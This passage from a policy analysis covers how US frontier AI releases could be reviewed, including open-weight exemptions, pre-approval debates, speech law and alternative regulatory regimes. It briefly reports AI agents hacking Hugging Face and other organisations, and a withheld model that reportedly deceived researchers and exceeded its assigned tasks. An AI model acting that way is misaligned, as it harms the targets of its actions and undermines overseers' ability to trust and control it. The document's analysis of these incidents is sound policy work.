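The White House framework of August 2026 excludes open-weight models from review. Officials have not published their reasons, but Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. A review of American open-weight models would have delayed Amazon but not Moonshot. American businesses already choose Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to customise. Eleven days before Ergo came out, the House committees published their finding that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the price and performance those businesses wanted.

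Congress has been moving in the same direction. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Mozilla, which supports open models, reported that month that Washington had debated banning them and decided against it.

Open models also let organisations run them privately, which keeps sensitive data in-house, and let safety researchers study them in ways that a hosted service does not allow. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. That is a good reason not to regulate small models, but a weak one for exempting the most powerful, since a rule for frontier models would not apply to the broadcaster. Mozilla's price figures are more relevant.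 In September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price.

The main objection is that the exemption exempts from review the releases that nobody can reverse, even though a hosted trial before such a release can be useful. It also gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier way to release a model, because doing so avoids a 30-day review.

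The argument that open models are too weak to need review has also become less convincing since August. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In November, the House committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead over China in cybersecurity. The measurements support a weaker claim, since Barry still puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. But models improve so quickly that an open model trailing by six months today may be more dangerous than the closed model that alarmed officials in the spring.

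Whether the exemption does harm depends on which model an American company publishes. It probably did little harm with Ergo, because stronger weights were already public. It could do a great deal if a company published a model equal to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above the best open model. A narrower exemption could cover only models no more capable than weights already in circulation and send the others to review. Officials would have to compare models separately for each danger, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind in general ability but about five months behind in hacking. American companies would rightly object that a Chinese competitor could still publish the leading open model without waiting, but a 30-day review is a short delay for a release that is permanent.

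### The export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration also did not restrict open weights when it tried to control closed ones. In January 2025, days before it left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Besides limiting chip exports, the framework would have required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to much of the world. An exception covered many transfers to companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

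Officials excluded published weights because they judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. They also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. Every advance in open models would therefore have reduced the number of closed models that needed a licence.

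The 2025 rule was narrower than Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. It controlled where a company could send model weights, so a customer in Brazil could still have used a model on American servers without a licence. Lutnick's letter required a licence even for that use. In terms of the leak calculation, the rule aimed to limit the number of holders abroad. This was a sensible use of licensing because it applied while the developer still controlled every copy, and it did not delay anyone's access to the hosted product. It could do nothing about imitation or independent development.

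Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule burdened innovation and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those objections were mainly about chips, but the administration dropped the controls on weights too. When the department wanted to restrict two models a year later, it had no general rule on weights to apply.

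### Weights compared with seeds and encryption software

Farmers who saved engineered seeds and programmers who shared the encryption program PGP also escaped licensing systems by copying. People copy model weights much as they copied PGP, and some want them about as much as farmers wanted the seeds.

| | Engineered seeds | Encryption software | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Land and a growing season | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, but running a large model is expensive |
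| Detecting copies | Cheap, if the tester knows which gene to look for | Encrypted messages stand out when few people send them | Hard on a private server, easier in a large commercial service |
| Recall | Takes years and needs the holders' cooperation | Impossible once copies are public | Hours for a hosted model, impossible for published weights |
| Value to the copier | High for soya and Bt cotton, none for LibertyLink rice 601 | Low for most people in the 1990s | High at first, then falls as better models appear |

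Governments had the most time to respond to seeds, because illegal soya took several seasons to spread across Rio Grande do Sul. PGP crossed borders as soon as someone posted it, and users could run it on an ordinary computer without depending on a company. A frontier model crosses borders just as quickly, but it needs expensive machines, so most users still depend on a cloud company, much as the farmers depended on grain buyers. This dependence gives governments an advantage, which will shrink if engineers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

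Weights would be the hardest of the three for inspectors to detect. Grain has to be shipped to a buyer, who can test it, but a model on a private server can't be identified from the outside, and its owner can retrain it until its outputs no longer resemble the original's.

The success of recalls has depended largely on whether people wanted to keep what they had. Hardly anyone wanted rice 601, but Brazilian farmers kept their soya. Many companies would have an even stronger reason to keep a model that someone else spent a fortune training.

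However, weights lose their commercial value much faster than a good crop variety. Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September 2026, and by 4 November Moonshot was giving away a model with the same score. Once a better model costs the same, most businesses will drop the old one without being ordered to. Attackers have less need to upgrade. A model that can break into a hospital's outdated software this year can still do it next year, unless the hospital updates it.

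## Should each deployment need its own approval?

Supporters and critics of case-by-case approval agree that the US government handled the releases of summer 2026 badly. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants the law to require a review of every frontier model and ban the release of any that fail. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes FDA-style approval but thinks the White House's informal version may be worse.

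### Acting before the harm

Supporters argue first that some harms would happen too fast or be too large to repair. In April 2026 Anthropic decided by itself not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator could have stopped a wide release. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier models to go through rigorous testing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and for their release to be "blocked or reversed" if they failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He expected serious biological risks to follow the cyber risks soon.

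Castro replies in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of heavy technology regulation. He argues that attackers already exploit insecure code and outdated systems without advanced AI, so the government should repair those systems instead of holding back models. Attackers could also turn to open-weight models from abroad. Both points are true, but a delay can still be useful, as it was for the defenders who received Mythos early. Sexton concedes that the catastrophes supporters of approval fear are still theoretical, although the hacking abilities are real.

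The second argument concerns competition. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to announce the adjustment. Even so, one careless developer could lead a more careful one to lower its standards. A legal requirement would relieve that pressure among the companies it covered. It would not cover Chinese developers, so American companies might worry about them even more.

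OpenAI has shown that a company can slow down during a race, but this is weak evidence that competition leaves companies free to be cautious, because an accident and a political threat came first. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing its AI development after its agents had hacked Hugging Face and other organisations. TechSpot noted that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down.

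Third, supporters want outsiders to test a model before its public release. Castro thinks voluntary testing already provides this, since most major developers take part and few have objected. He would give CAISI more money for this testing. Sexton answers that a company can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants. Castro could fairly respond that developers may show more to a tester who cannot block their product. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company would still decide whether its own product is safe enough to sell.

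### Delay and unclear standards

Castro's main practical objection is that approval would take too long. Developers often replace their models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Sexton accepts that agencies can be far too slow. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it.

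A review with a firm deadline would be a much smaller burden, because a company can work on its next model while officials review the current one. If every review took 30 days, users would get each model a month late but would get just as many models. This is true even when releases are close together. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, at most 11 weeks later, and a 30-day review would have taken up about 40% of that time. The delay would grow only if applications queued or officials kept asking for more evidence. Sexton would also give defenders of critical infrastructure access first, so most of the wait would fall on ordinary customers.

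That does not fully answer Castro, who also worries about uncertainty. A company that cannot predict the approval decision may avoid an experiment, and no one will record the products lost as a result.

Londoño focuses on the lack of a standard. By July, officials had let Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 go ahead, but the public did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what had later made them safe enough. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) had raised the same problem in June, when nobody could say who should make such decisions or on what evidence. But these complaints are about informal and secret approval. Londoño writes that a process set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. He wants a law limited to significant risks, with clear criteria and checks on the regulator.

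Sexton's proposal only partly meets this demand. He wants evaluations to be as open as practical and decisions to be temporary and reversible where possible. But his central test is whether a model is "safe to release", and he does not say how much risk is acceptable. The policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June is narrower. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. A model would fail if it posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards on. Testers would at least know which dangers to look for, but officials and companies would still argue over what counts as "significant".

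### Political abuse

Castro and Londoño both expect officials to use approval against companies they dislike. Sexton shares the concern and asks whether the administration would have issued the same order if someone had reported a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in ability to Fable 5. He cites a comparison of how well the two models write software, but that is a weak measure of how dangerous they are. Anthropic's finding that GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities is better evidence for his point.

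The Center for American Progress imagines worse abuses. Officials could name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election. They could delay one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's outputs. The Center argues that under an unpublished framework, outsiders might never find out about such abuses, though it does not claim that any have happened.

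Supporters reply that the government already has this power. Sexton says a standing veto over releases is the status quo and thinks a law could limit it. The critics can fairly answer that an approval law would also make retaliation easier in one respect. To stop Fable 5, the Commerce Secretary had to sign an order and accept the publicity. Under an approval requirement without a deadline, the Secretary could block a model by not answering.

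Londoño goes too far in concluding that companies that refuse testing will probably face retaliation. He reports that Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test its model before it was restricted, so the episode offers little evidence about what happens to companies that refuse. Taking part did not protect Anthropic because, as Sexton notes, the officials who restricted the model had not been involved in the earlier evaluations. A statute could correct this by requiring anyone who restricts a model to consider the existing test results.

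Anthropic's framework has the most developed protections against abuse. It offers lawmakers several that they could combine. The agency might have to sue before it could block anything, with temporary orders for emergencies that would lapse unless a court upheld them. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. It might also be able to act only on four listed violations:

- The developer did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
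- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Under the last restriction, a political appointee could not block a model merely because he thought it dangerous. The government's experts could not block one either, even if they found a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed. Choosing the evaluator would therefore be the most important decision in the system. Anthropic recognises that companies may look for a lenient one, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

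The framework is also weaker than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer could release a model without prior approval, and the agency would act only after a violation. It could then seek to prohibit the company's next models until the company had corrected the violation.

### Who gains from review

Critics often say that approval protects large companies, because they can spread the cost over more revenue. There is no good public figure for what a frontier review costs, but if one cost $5 million, it would take up 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget and 10% of a $50 million one. The burden on small firms also depends on whether the law covers them. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A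 start-up would not face the cost until it grew past these thresholds, when the full cost would apply at once.

The secrecy of the White House framework is better evidence of an advantage for large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials had previewed the framework with selected companies and generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. A company that has read the rules can plan its tests and launch date around them, while a competitor approaching the frontier has to guess what they require.

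This advantage depends on the text being secret, however, and would largely disappear if the White House published it. Its value to the large companies is also limited for now, because the framework exempts open-weight models and probably leaves out most smaller firms. The review applies to the leading companies, and a month's wait hurts the one with the best model most, since foreign rivals can use the time to catch up.

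Big developers do not all want approval, which suggests that it does not simply serve their interests. OpenAI published a proposal in June under which the government's evaluator could not block a release, and Anthropic published its own eight days later. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the two as sharply different on this point. Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* suggests that Anthropic could benefit from the June order, because the order left the industry wanting a more predictable legal process of the kind Anthropic had requested. Anthropic could also gain if the law made its rivals spend as much on safeguards as it does. These potential benefits are a reason to examine Anthropic's proposal closely, but they do not make it wrong.

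Licensed evaluators would also gain, because companies would be legally required to hire them. Officials would gain influence over a very valuable industry, so Castro expects companies to compete on their relations with regulators as well as on the quality of their models.

### Whether a release is speech

Castro compares AI models to publications, for which American governments generally cannot require advance permission. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how courts might treat this comparison. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. It probably does not protect weights, because they are instructions to a machine and no one reads them to learn an idea. It probably does protect text that a person produces with a model, as that person's speech.

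The argument that the First Amendment does not protect model weights relies on reading the withdrawn 1999 *Bernstein* opinion as denying protection to object code, but the opinion left that question open. A publisher of weights could also point out that researchers study them to learn how models work. For a hosted model, the status of the weights may matter little, because the company could argue that blocking the service restricts what its users can write and read.

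The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or AI output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against its maker, Character Technologies. Mark and Scher sensibly advise lawmakers to assume strong speech protection anyway and write a law that would survive it.

Such a law would have to satisfy the rules on prior restraint. They are strictest when the government forbids publishing particular information, and it must then show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government failed to justify stopping the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In 1979 it did persuade a district judge to block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

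Courts apply a more lenient test to licensing schemes. According to Mark and Scher, a scheme that restricts speech must set clear standards, require prompt decisions, let applicants go to court, and place the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. That burden is hard to reconcile with case-by-case approval, which is meant to make the developer show that its model is safe. Congress might address this by requiring the developer to submit its evidence first, then requiring the government to prove its case before a judge if it refuses approval.

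Courts may not require all these safeguards if the scheme is content-neutral, meaning it does not depend on what anyone says. A test of whether a model tries to copy itself to another computer is about conduct, but a test of whether it explains how to make a pathogen is at least partly about the content of its answers. A rule based on content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and courts uphold few such rules.

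Mark and Scher think a rule against help with biological weapons could survive a court challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect a rule aimed at loss of control to be harder to defend, because a judge might find that risk too speculative.

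A later case also helps the government. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States, where about 170 million people used it. The court assumed that the law affected speech but accepted the government's concern about China's access to users' data. That concern had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok, so a refusal to approve a model because of its answers would be harder to defend.

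### Authority and fair procedure

An approval system also needs a clear basis in statute. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need explicit authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. In February 2026 it ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. A president who based a permanent approval system on the export-control law would therefore take a considerable legal risk. Mark and Scher think the Defense Production Act would also be a poor basis because it is meant to secure supplies for national defence.

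Even with a new statute, the agency could take most of a year to issue its rules. Under the ordinary procedure, the White House budget office can spend 90 days reviewing a draft, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can spend another 90 days on the final version. These steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. If the agency also wants to send developers a standard questionnaire, preparing the request for approval may take 208 days and the budget office's review another 60.

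These delays apply to general rules, so a company would not face them with each model. But the agency might have to change its tests several times a year. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from the budget office's review and from public comment. This would make the agency faster, but the critics value public comment, which is one of the main ways for small companies and outside scientists to challenge a bad standard.

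The constitution's guarantee of due process limits how officials can take away a company's approval. The company would normally be entitled to notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be liable. In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing, as Chicago did when it seized spoiled food in a case the court decided in 1908. An AI law could let officials suspend a dangerous model immediately, provided the company got a prompt hearing afterwards. Setting expiry dates for approvals would also limit how long a company could claim a right to keep one.

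The Constitution gives less protection to a company that thinks officials have singled it out. The company would have to prove that officials deliberately treated it differently from similar companies without any rational reason, and Mark and Scher consider such a claim very unlikely to succeed. Officials can usually find some difference between two models. If Congress wants companies to be treated equally, it should therefore write that requirement into the statute, as Anthropic proposes.

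### One failed safeguard under six arrangements

Suppose a company launches a hosted model and says its filters block 99% of attempts to get help with attacks on industrial control systems. Three weeks later, before anyone has been hurt, an outside researcher gets past the filters in most attempts.

| Arrangement | Chance to find the flaw before launch | After the researcher's report |
|---|---|---|
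| Case-by-case approval | Official testers try to get past the filters | Officials can suspend the approval |
| Entity-based regulation | Supervisors examine how the company tests its filters | Depends on the powers in the law |
| California's SB 53 | The company tests the model and publishes a summary | Possible fine for a false claim, but no power to stop the model |
| Emergency stop power | None | An order, if the danger is severe enough |
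| Liability | The company may test more carefully to avoid damages | Little until someone is harmed |
| The company's own standards | Internal tests, and a decision not to launch | The company chooses between repair and withdrawal |

Before launch, approval is better than the alternatives only if official testers find flaws the company missed. They might well have missed the one in Fable 5, since Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of even the original safeguards. An approval law would still have given officials a proper way to suspend the model after launch, without an export order aimed at foreigners.

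Under entity-based regulation, a company is covered because of its size or activities, and regulators supervise everything it does that could be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This threshold would spare small firms, and they expect it to need fewer updates than one based on training compute. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at programming even though it almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold.

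They also argue that a model's safety depends on the systems around it. A thief might steal a secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the monitoring. Two models that are each fairly harmless might be dangerous together. A regulator that looks only at finished models could miss these risks. A regulator that supervises the company also does not have to decide whether changing a filter creates a new model. It can require the company to report any decision that substantially raises the risk.

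In the example, a supervisor might have asked beforehand how the company arrived at 99%. It is uncertain whether the supervisor could stop the model afterwards, because Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open. The duties they consider range from disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants, which need a separate operating licence for each site. An entity-based law could therefore include approval of individual releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan also admit that their approach would cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers.

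California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), explains that the law leaves companies to design their own precautions and lets officials check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

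The company in the example might not have to report the researcher's finding to the state. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone. A broken filter that has caused no harm would probably not qualify. The state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the 99% claim was materially false, but the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

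SB 53 also does not require an independent audit. Anthropic supported the law, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency is no longer enough. Under the proposal, an outside evaluator would see a company's unredacted safety reports, have access to its best models and publish any disagreement. Such an evaluator could have exposed a weak test behind the 99% figure. But it would mainly review risk reports that appear every six months, so the review might come after the launch.

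An emergency power could work within hours, but a weak filter alone would probably not count as the imminent catastrophe that the July FRONTIER bill requires before the power can be used. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Liability would do even less at this stage, though it might persuade the company to fix the filter quickly, since a known flaw would weaken its defense in court after an attack.

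Relying on a company's own standards is the only arrangement that needs no new law, and it can work. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Nobody ordered OpenAI to give up this valuable launch, and it published the system card for the model's successor, GPT-6.2, seven weeks later.

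Outsiders have little basis for judging how reliably a company would do this again. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI overhauled its rules in August 2026, after its models reached the "Critical" level for hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The company therefore writes the standard, applies it and can change it. In the example, it would also have to admit that it had misled its customers. Anthropic considered the June breach of Fable 5 narrow, and would probably have kept the model online while repairing the filter.

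Government review might not have caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. The benchmark in the June order covers only hacking, so it would not show whether a model deceives the people it works for. OpenAI's researchers found the deception because they were testing for it.
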